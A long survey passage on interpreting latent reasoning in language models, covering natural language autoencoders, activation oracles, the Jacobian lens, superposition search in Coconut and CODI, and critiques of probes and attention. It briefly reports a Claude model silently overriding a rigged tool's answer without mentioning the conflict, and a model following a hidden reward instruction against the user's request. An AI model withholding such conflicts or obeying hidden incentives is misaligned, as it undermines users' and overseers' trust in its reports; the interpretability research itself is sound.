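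Nothing in this objective requires readable English, so the Anthropic team first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then discouraged the describer from drifting from that style. The team measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. Training on the summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

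One case comes close to recovering an unwritten inference step. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the problem, and it outweighed the tool's result. Most of the evidence for the hypothesis therefore came from the attribution graph rather than from the descriptions that suggested it.

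*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a newer version, built for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The describer receives activations from 28 layers and a blend of activations from earlier positions. In a short final phase of training, another language model rewards true claims about the text and penalizes false ones. Most test scores improved.

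One of their tests requires Qwen to answer math problems immediately, with just a number. The describer reads the activations at the last token before the answer, and a judge checks whether its text mentions a technique that could plausibly have produced that answer, such as Vieta's formula. Scores rose early in training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the solution method may be less useful for rebuilding an activation than other details, so the describer mentions it less as training continues. The test is also lenient, since a technique can suit a problem without being the one Qwen used.

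### Reading or guessing

If a describer can recover most of the question from the model's activation on Walt's walking problem, it can solve the problem itself and report 4×6=24, whatever the model did. Hiding the question, as SELR does, offers less protection here, because the activation may contain the question.

Li and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem. They reused six sets of factual questions (such as what currency a country uses) from earlier tests of describers. A describer trained on LatentQA averaged 64% with Llama-3.1-8B, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the original text and no activations. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a describer has read anything beyond the input.

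A better test needs facts that the model under study knows and the describer doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned a model on their biographies. The describer then had to name those attributes from the model's activations. The results for the person's country show how much it relied on its own knowledge:

| Facts the model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA describer |
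|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented people and invented countries | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% score fell when the countries no longer matched the names, apparently because the describer had been guessing the country from the name. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the describer but not to the model it was reading. A describer that reported only what the model had learned would have scored zero, but the LatentQA describer gave the attribute it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had ten or fewer possible values.

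Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy reached about 14% on open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had no other access to these facts, so the improvement on the open models suggests that the oracles read some of the facts from the activations. But most of their answers were still wrong. Some of the errors may come from the models under study, which answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. This suggests that they had not stored the facts very robustly.

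#### Whether reconstruction catches inventions

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue, autoencoders have one advantage over oracles because nobody asks them leading questions. If a description mentions Russian without prompting, that is better evidence than a "yes" to the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?" But the researchers also found that their describers often invent details. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 describer's claims about themes in the input text were correct, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details.

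A description can support a good reconstruction even when most of its claims are false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim did more damage on average than losing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which one autoencoder started from deliberately false descriptions of the text. After training, 99.3% of the claims in its descriptions were false, yet the descriptions explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for an autoencoder that started normally.

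The likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from descriptions of the ending alone reached 67%. The experiment shows that false descriptions can still produce a good reconstruction score. Claude's describers may not be equally unreliable, though, because the normal autoencoder in this experiment was much worse than Anthropic's, with only 7.6% of its claims true by the end.

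Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, state the general objection that a text can identify an activation without explaining what it does, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without summarizing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares each description with a single activation and does not require the description to rule out another account.

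#### Testing descriptions by changing something

Editing a description gives more direct evidence. When Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

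This might mean only that the added vector made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment addressed that possibility with a hidden instruction that rewarded even numbers. The model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the resulting vector made odd numbers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that it could represent the instructions or a tendency toward one kind of output rather than a belief about rewards. The edits also test the difference between two descriptions more than whether the first one is true. For example, the vector produced by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" might alter couplets in which the model never planned a rabbit.

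Bazzani and Mossing's hint test comes closer to testing whether a description shows what led to an answer. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the mark and ask again to find out whether the mark caused the error. A judge then tries to determine from the description whether it did. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither further training nor the new design raised them further.

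The two researchers also cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, training a model to describe activations better won't provide that information, and researchers will have to find the causes of behavior by experiment.

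### The J-lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a fixed calculation rather than a describer, which could produce false descriptions. Like vocabulary projection, it produces a ranked list of tokens, but it first translates a vector from the middle of the network into the form used by the last layer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find this translation by calculating how a tiny change to an activation would alter the final-layer state, both at the same position and at later ones. The answer for one pair of positions is a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

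J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ, for all t′ ≥ t

lens(hₜ) = softmax(W · norm(J hₜ))

Here hₜ is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, h_final,t′ is the final-layer state at position t′, and W and norm are the output weights and rescaling used in vocabulary projection. If J left every vector unchanged, this would be ordinary vocabulary projection. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the top tokens are words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the J-lens also gives readable results in earlier layers, where vocabulary projection doesn't.

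The J-lens recovered intermediate steps that Claude models never wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appears in its middle layers. Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 directly when given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and in its layers 21 reached the top of the J-lens's list first, then 42, then 49. As with vocabulary projection, a person still has to supply the operations that connect these numbers.

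Gurnee and colleagues tested these readouts by swapping one concept for another inside the model. Each token has its own direction in the activations, and they exchanged the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions while leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. On 50 questions that required one unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

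One test checked whether the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, "8". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model first identifies the spider and then its number of legs.

They also tested whether the readable part of an activation matters more than the rest. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations from prompts that implied it, then split the average into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it alone redirected 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when they held the J-lens part fixed. In another experiment, they removed the strongest J-lens directions at each position. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell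 close to zero. Accuracy on GSM8k problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

These interventions are stronger evidence than any of the describers' results, but they also show how a readout can mislead. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether Sonnet had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping in "French" changed the language Sonnet named, but Sonnet still continued the text in fluent Spanish, so only the naming task depended on the word in the J-lens.

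The method is also limited to concepts that fit in one token, and in a broader set of swaps, number words were among the least reliable. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method favors "coherent" directions, roughly those along which a small change grows in a consistent way as it passes through the network. The method finds such directions in open models better than standard methods do, but it could miss a reasoning step represented in some other way.

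### An activation oracle for CODI

Models trained to describe another model's internal states have had little success with latent reasoning models so far. The undated *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* records an attempt to train one such model, an activation oracle, for a version of CODI built on Llama-3.2-1B. The main obstacle was finding questions to train it on, because writing a correct answer to "What is the model doing in this step?" requires already knowing how to interpret the step.

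The experimenter settled on three tasks with answers that a program could check. The oracle had to say how deleting a latent thought would affect the final answer, predict that answer early, and reconstruct the question from the latent thoughts and the answer. The resulting explanations were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle said it was thinking "72", which was the final answer. According to the notes, the problem was the training tasks, all of which involved the final answer. Yet vocabulary projection on the same model gave much higher scores to the numbers and operations in the gold traces than to wrong ones, so the oracle had useful information available but hadn't learned to report it.

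An autoencoder would remove the need for questions, but it would still need descriptions to start from. Anthropic used summaries of the preceding text, and the text before one of CODI's latent thoughts is the math problem. A describer that starts by summarizing the problem could easily learn to solve it and output its own solution as a description of CODI's reasoning. Starting from gold traces instead would bias it toward the standard solution.

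A describer trained on the base model might also work on a version trained to reason in latent thoughts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model, with little loss in reconstruction. Learning to reason in latent thoughts may change the model too much for this to hold. The J-lens would probably add little to vocabulary projection for the latent thoughts themselves, because they come from the final layer, where the two methods agree. It could be more useful for the intermediate layers.

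Problems that the reasoning model gets wrong would be a good test of any such describer. In the problem about Bailey's savings, where the readouts showed Coconut's mistake, a describer that solved the problem itself instead of reading Coconut's internal states would be more likely to report the correct subtraction.

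## The view that some latent reasoning has no step-by-step translation

Researchers use vocabulary projection, trained decoders and describers to look for a sequence of steps to report, but some doubt that there is always one to find. They argue that a vector can hold several partial solutions at once, whereas a written chain of thought has to commit to one of them whenever it adds a word. If a model keeps several lines of reasoning open and gradually drops all but one, a chain that includes only that one misreports the process, even if every statement in it is true.

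The argument also depends on trained models reasoning this way in practice, which is a stronger claim than that a vector could hold several solutions. Most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

### Coconut's search through a graph

Breadth-first search finds a route through a graph by taking one step along every path, then another, and so on, rather than following one path to its end before backing up. Hao and colleagues concluded that Coconut does something like this on the category puzzles of ProsQA.

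The evidence relies on Coconut's ability to switch back to words after any number of latent thoughts. In one puzzle, Alex belongs directly to the categories lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. When the model had to continue in words after one latent thought, it gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", a category that follows from grimpus. A model that had committed to lempus after the first thought would have missed rorpus. Across the test set, the model spread its probability over several candidates after one thought and concentrated it more after two.

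Hao and colleagues also suggest that waiting helps because a category near the end of a path leads to few others, which makes it easier to judge than one near the start. The model's probabilities did separate right from wrong categories more clearly near the ends of paths. On Alex's puzzle, the model trained to write its steps reached a dead end and then invented the link "Every yumpus is a rempus".

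The probabilities are weaker evidence of parallel search than they seem. An ordinary language model also spreads probability over several words just before it picks one, and this need not mean that it has explored what follows from each. The 0.33 for "lempus" may only reflect uncertainty about the next word. Hao and colleagues also trained a version with fixed pause tokens in place of the thoughts, which scored 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. Aswal and colleagues later found the same search-like pattern in a model of this kind, which does not feed its hidden states back in as input.

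### How one vector can hold a whole search

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that continuous thoughts can carry out a breadth-first search. They specified the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand. Its input is a list of one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two candidate destinations, only one of which the start leads to. After c thoughts, the model's latest thought is

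t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c links of the start, |V_c| is the number of nodes in that set, and u_v is the vector for node v. The node vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so adding one doesn't disturb the rest.

Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and the question is whether A leads to E or to G.

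| Thoughts so far | Nodes reached | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | u_A |
| 1 | A, B, C | (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)/√5 |

The model gets from one row to the next as follows.

1. **Label the links.** The first layer copies the vectors of each link's two ends to the position that marks the link.
2. **Expand.** In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose starting node it already contains, and adds the node at the other end. From {A, B, C}, it picks up D and E together. It ignores F→G because it doesn't contain F.
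3. **Clean up.** A final stage removes faint traces of other nodes, gives the remaining ones equal weight and rescales the vector to length 1.

The model answers by comparing the last thought with the two candidates. The thought's overlap with E is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and its overlap with G is zero, so the model answers E. A written chain that started with B would reach a dead end at D and have to go back to C.

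Latent reasoning could save many steps on a large graph. The hand-built model needs no more thoughts than the graph's diameter, the greatest number of links separating any two connected nodes. The best known method for a model that has a fixed number of layers and writes its steps takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning could use a faster method, so they haven't proved that it must be slower on this task.

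They then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four links, giving each category its own token. It solved nearly all of the puzzles with continuous thoughts. The same network solved about 75% when it wrote out its steps, and a twelve-layer network doing the same solved 83%. The model using continuous thoughts searched broadly at first but increasingly favored the solution. While producing its first thought, it gave links from reachable nodes an average attention score of 2.12, and other links 0.04. By the fourth thought, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the path to the answer scored 2.23. The model had not copied the broad search from its training, which showed it only correct paths. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) extends the theory to how training can produce such states.

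In the worked example, the final thought holds a set of nodes but not how the model reached them, so the vector alone doesn't show whether the model reached E through B or C. The process is still easy to put into words: "A leads to B and C. From these we can reach D and E. E is a candidate and G isn't among the nodes reached." This describes the hand-built model's steps faithfully and in order, though it doesn't give a single path from A to E.

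*MUX* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trains latent thoughts toward weighted mixtures of words, and proves that these mixtures lose no information and that a model using them can carry out an exact breadth-first search. A vector can therefore hold many options and still be fully translatable if the model's designers choose a suitable encoding.

### Written reasoning as a narrow channel

A broader version of the argument applies to any kind of reasoning. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe written text as a bottleneck that inevitably loses some of the underlying reasoning. Their comparison uses two upper limits:

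information in a written chain ≤ N · log₂|V| bits

information in latent steps ≤ T · g · d · B bits

N is the number of tokens in the chain, and |V| is the vocabulary size. T is the number of latent steps, g is the number of vectors in each step, d is the number of entries in each vector, and B is the number of bits each entry can reliably store.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a token can carry at most log₂(50,257), or about 15.6 bits. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the ratio at about 2,700 for a model with 2,560 numbers per vector.

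These figures describe how much a vector could store, and a model may use very little of that capacity. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which uses a similar formula for compressing the output of software tools, counts only the "effective" coordinates of a vector and explicitly assumes that every combination of their values can occur. A trained network probably produces a tiny fraction of those combinations, and many slightly different vectors will lead it to the same next step. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that latent states may also contain noise and accidental correlations. Aswal and colleagues found that a thought's influence on the output often comes from a few directions within the vector.

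Coconut also computes its thoughts without randomness. The question and the model's weights determine every number in a thought, so the thought can only put information they already contain into a more useful form.

An explanation can use as many tokens as it needs, so comparing a thought with a single token is also misleading. Recording which of the 23 nodes in an average ProsQA graph a search has reached takes 23 bits, one per node, and two GPT-2 tokens can hold 31 bits. Listing the nodes' invented names would take more tokens, because English is an inefficient code for sets of categories, but a short paragraph would be enough. On this test, at least, the capacity of text does not prevent a faithful explanation.

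### Thoughts that influence distant thoughts

The order of latent thoughts poses a separate problem. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, mapped how the steps influence one another in Coconut and CODI, using three base models with up to 4 billion parameters. (This is a different Li from the one who tested describers on invented people.) On GSM8K problems, they replaced one latent thought with zeros, let the model continue, and read its answer at a later thought. The influence of thought t on thought s is

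W(t, s) = average of KL(p_s ‖ p_s after erasing thought t)

where p_s is the set of probabilities the model gives for the tokens of the correct answer when read at thought s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For comparison, they divided the written chains of ordinary models into as many as six segments and treated the hidden state at the end of each segment as a step.

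In the written chains, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighboring steps. An even spread would have put only a third there, since five of the 15 possible pairs among six steps are neighbors. In the latent models, much less of the influence was between neighbors, and the strongest links often skipped several thoughts. Early thoughts in Coconut often had their strongest effect on the final thought. CODI had fewer direct links from early to final thoughts, and its pattern varied more between base models.

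If this is right, we can't treat a thought's position as a step number. The position shows when the model computed the thought, but not what the thought depends on or where the model will use it. In experiments by Cywinski and colleagues, only CODI's third and fifth vectors mattered, which fits this view. A decoder that printed one line per thought and began each with "therefore" would show connections that the model never made.

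The contrast between written and latent steps may be partly due to the method. In an ordinary model, the final-layer state at the end of a segment can affect later text only through the next word the model picks. A latent thought goes back into the network whole, and every later position can attend to it, so erasing the two doesn't disturb the model equally. The measure also records changes in the answer rather than in the content of the later thought. If the answer takes shape mainly in the last thoughts, the effect of erasing almost anything will be clearest there. Li and colleagues add that replacing a thought with zeros may put the model in a state it never normally enters.

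Even if the skipped connections are real, text can describe them. In the problem about Carmen's puzzle-solving time, the steps are 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. The second step doesn't depend on the first, and the third uses both. Mathematicians handle more complicated cases by numbering their lines and writing "from 2 and 5". Such an explanation is longer and harder to follow than a plain list, but it still proceeds in steps.

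### Do trained models keep several paths open?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether models actually reason in superposition. They counted a model as doing so if its hidden state, when projected onto the vocabulary, spread probability over several possible continuations. They examined models with no latent training, pretrained models fine-tuned as Coconut models, and small models that learned latent reasoning from scratch.

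For the untrained case, the researchers used Soft Thinking, a method that feeds an ordinary language model a weighted average of its most likely next words instead of one word. If the model explored several options at once, its middle layers should have stayed more uncertain than they do with ordinary words. In QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they were just as certain. Replacing an average with its most likely word barely changed the hidden states (cosine similarity 0.996). One reason is that the averages usually consisted almost entirely of one word, but mixtures with equal weights also collapsed to a single reading. When the model was uncertain, it was often between punctuation marks or prepositions.

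For the trained models, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy on ProsQA.

| Model | How it learned latent reasoning | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | Fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | Fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2 style, 2 layers | From scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
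| GPT-2 style, 12 layers | From scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly depended on their latent thoughts. When GPT-2's thoughts were projected onto its vocabulary, the final answer dominated from the start, with no progress along the path. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer while processing the question and then copies it from thought to thought. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next category had the highest probability at each intermediate step, but neighboring categories that didn't lead to the answer kept a substantial share, as expected of a search that hasn't yet settled on a path.

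The drop to 13.8% probably exaggerates how much the small model relied on its thoughts. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the model must often have named some other category. The fine-tuned models had an easier test because they only had to score the two options. The small model had also learned to answer after a certain number of thoughts, so removing them all put it in an unfamiliar situation.

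Rizvi-Martel and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the models. The first is pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next word. When they fed equal mixtures of words to Pythia-1B, a small open model, its uncertainty fell sharply in the last layers, and this tendency developed gradually across its training checkpoints. Pretraining can't be the only cause, though, because a small model that had first learned to write its steps still kept several options open.

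The other explanation is the width of the vectors. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 numbers per vector scored 96.0% with its thoughts and 30.9% without them. One with twelve layers and 320 numbers per vector scored 72.4% with its thoughts and 70.0% without them. A deep, narrow network has less room to store options and more layers in which to find the answer directly. The construction by Zhu and colleagues also needs wide vectors, because keeping the nodes' vectors at right angles to one another requires at least as many entries per vector as there are nodes.

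Some evidence points to superposition in arithmetic too. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) trained a latent model and compared its thoughts with several valid solutions to each GSM8K problem. On average, the thoughts contained evidence for three or four solutions at once, and more when the model compressed its reasoning further. This count may be too high, because different solutions to a school math problem often share intermediate results. A thought that encoded only the intermediate result 40 would match every solution that includes it.

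Li and colleagues looked for competing answers rather than competing paths, and their result depended on how they read the model's thoughts. They used yes-or-no questions that the model answered differently on different runs. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, one already scored much higher after the first thought. A separate probe of the same thoughts found considerable support for both answers until the last thought. The probe's result may mean that the model still represents the lower-scoring answer, but a probe that can't read a thought will also give each answer about half the probability.

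Keeping options open may be desirable only on some tasks. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that a model that stays uncertain can explore, but accumulates errors when it has to calculate exactly. They use this trade-off to explain why Coconut does much better on ProsQA than on GSM8K. If they are right, superposition should appear mainly in search problems, and the readable numbers in arithmetic are unsurprising.

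### No translation, no short translation, or no chain

The argument can lead to the conclusion that no translation into words exists, that no short translation exists, or that no translation is a chain of steps. These conclusions differ greatly in strength.

Nobody has shown that any latent reasoning lacks a step-by-step translation. Search by superposition, the best-understood example, has an exact translation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest a more promising candidate, which they call flexibility. A model might compute intermediate values that correspond to no word or combination of words. They would have missed such values in their tests because they looked for options expressed in the vocabulary. The unfamiliar inference steps that the Microsoft team reported in 2017 could be an example. But failing to find a translation is only weak evidence that none exists.

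The claim that no short translation exists has theoretical support for some problems. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat a computation as a network of simple operations. A written chain can do these operations one at a time, so its length grows with the number of operations. A latent model can do all the operations at one level together, so its number of steps grows only with the number of levels. To add eight numbers in pairs, a written chain needs seven additions, while a latent model needs three rounds. However, the latent model needs a larger network for larger problems. Xu and Sato prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that latent models can solve some problems that written chains can't when both have very few steps relative to the size of the problem.

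That result concerns models that have to write out their steps in order to compute. Someone explaining a finished computation can summarize it, for instance as "the model followed every link from A until it reached E". A complete record would fit on a page for a ProsQA puzzle, which has a few dozen links, but for a graph with millions of links it would be too long to read, and people would have to trust the summary.

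The evidence supports the claim that some latent reasoning doesn't form a chain, but only for Zhu and colleagues' hand-built model and for small, shallow models trained from scratch. If such a model answered the puzzle about Tom, reporting only the path from terpus to brimpus to lempus would leave out the other categories it had tracked. Even in models trained from scratch, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that this pattern faded as the number of layers grew. On three-step puzzles, versions with eight and twelve layers showed the answer early, without tracking the categories in between.

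For fine-tuned models such as the original Coconut, the latent thoughts don't appear to contain a search that a chain could misreport. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that these models might still search while they process the question. If they do, the search takes place in the model's layers at the positions of the question's words, and reading the latent thoughts won't reveal it.

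## The view that a readable state is not yet an explanation

Hao and colleagues saw signs of a search in Coconut's thoughts on category puzzles, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found worked solutions in the thoughts of arithmetic models. Aswal and colleagues accept that such patterns exist but object to concluding that the model reasons in the way the patterns suggest. Chang and colleagues drew that kind of conclusion when they recovered written steps from latent thoughts and called the thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning.

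The objection is older than Coconut and CODI. Researchers were already arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and what it means to decode a fact from a hidden state.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention gives each word of a text a weight. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map, assuming that the most heavily weighted words had caused the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks that process a text in both directions before attention combines the results.

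In Jain and Wallace's main example, a model gave a bad movie review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and put a lot of weight on "waste". They kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different weights that would leave the score unchanged. They found a set that emphasized "was" and still gave 0.01, so a heat map could highlight either word for the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006.

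Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with the effect of deleting each word. On movie reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. They suspected that the correlation was low because the recurrent network mixes information from many words into each hidden state. The state at "was" may contain information about "waste", so a high weight shows which position the model drew on but not which word mattered.

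Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found them separately for each text, after training. A fairer rival would be a complete model that had learned to attend differently, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one to minimize

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the new model and the original, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. TVD measures how much the predictions differ, KL measures how much the weights differ, and λ sets the balance between the two. On all four datasets they tried, they found new models that performed about as well as the original with clearly different weights, though these weights were usually less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.

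Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word separately. On movie reviews, this network had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's. The original weights had therefore captured real information about the words, even though other weights could support the same predictions. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation, but not the only one. Whether that is enough depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

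Their simplest test replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones throughout the original model. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped that dataset, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Sarah Wiegreffe later took the same approach with Connor Dilgren, checking which tasks needed latent thoughts before trying to decode any. They decoded only those from the arithmetic tasks.

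### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from another model's hidden states. A successful probe may have found the property in the states or may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these two cases apart.

Their example is predicting parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined

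selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the more powerful probe could memorize nearly all the random tags, its score on real tags was weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

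*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticizes the control task that assigns each word a random tag. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes. The control task therefore rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble natural language, which makes it an odd standard for a task that depends on context.

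Later researchers have adapted the controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of thought will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. To rule this out, the paper also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284. A similar check would suit latent thoughts, because CODI tends to keep particular results at particular positions.

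Hewitt and Liang's criticism applies less to vocabulary projection than to a trained probe, because projection uses the model's own output layer and adds no new weights that could memorize answers. It applies more directly to the linear map that Chang and colleagues trained between latent thoughts and written steps.

### False positives and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested so many spots that some would match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with randomized weights. Given 300 sentences from movie reviews, a simple probe could still predict from BERT's hidden states, better than chance, whether a review was positive. The random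 network had learned nothing about opinions, but its hidden states probably reflected which words a sentence contained.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove some such findings, but it would not fix a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. The paper gives the example of a researcher who shows that a concept is decodable and reports that the network computes it. The paper recommends repeating each analysis on a system that lacks the supposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights or a partly trained one. Twenty random versions can be enough, because a result that beats them all has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

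Even when an explanation passes such tests, other explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a tiny network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, yet 85 different parts of it could compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each part had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

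Interventions didn't establish which of two XOR algorithms a network implemented. Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that might represent each algorithm's intermediate values, then swapped those values between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow these to one either.

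These networks are far smaller than GPT-2, and many of the explanations differ only in which neurons they assign to a step. Whether a model solved Walt's walking problem by way of 28 or 37 is a coarser question, which an intervention can often answer. But the result shows that an explanation can pass a causal test without being the only one that would. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people with practical aims could accept several explanations, provided these predict the model's behavior or help control it.

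### Matched controls for Coconut and CODI

A network with random weights is too easy a comparison for latent reasoning, because nobody expects it to produce correct intermediate results. Aswal and colleagues therefore compared Coconut and CODI with trained models that lacked or changed one feature. (Maxime Peyrard is a coauthor of this study and of the two papers just described, so much of the recent case comes from one group in Grenoble.)

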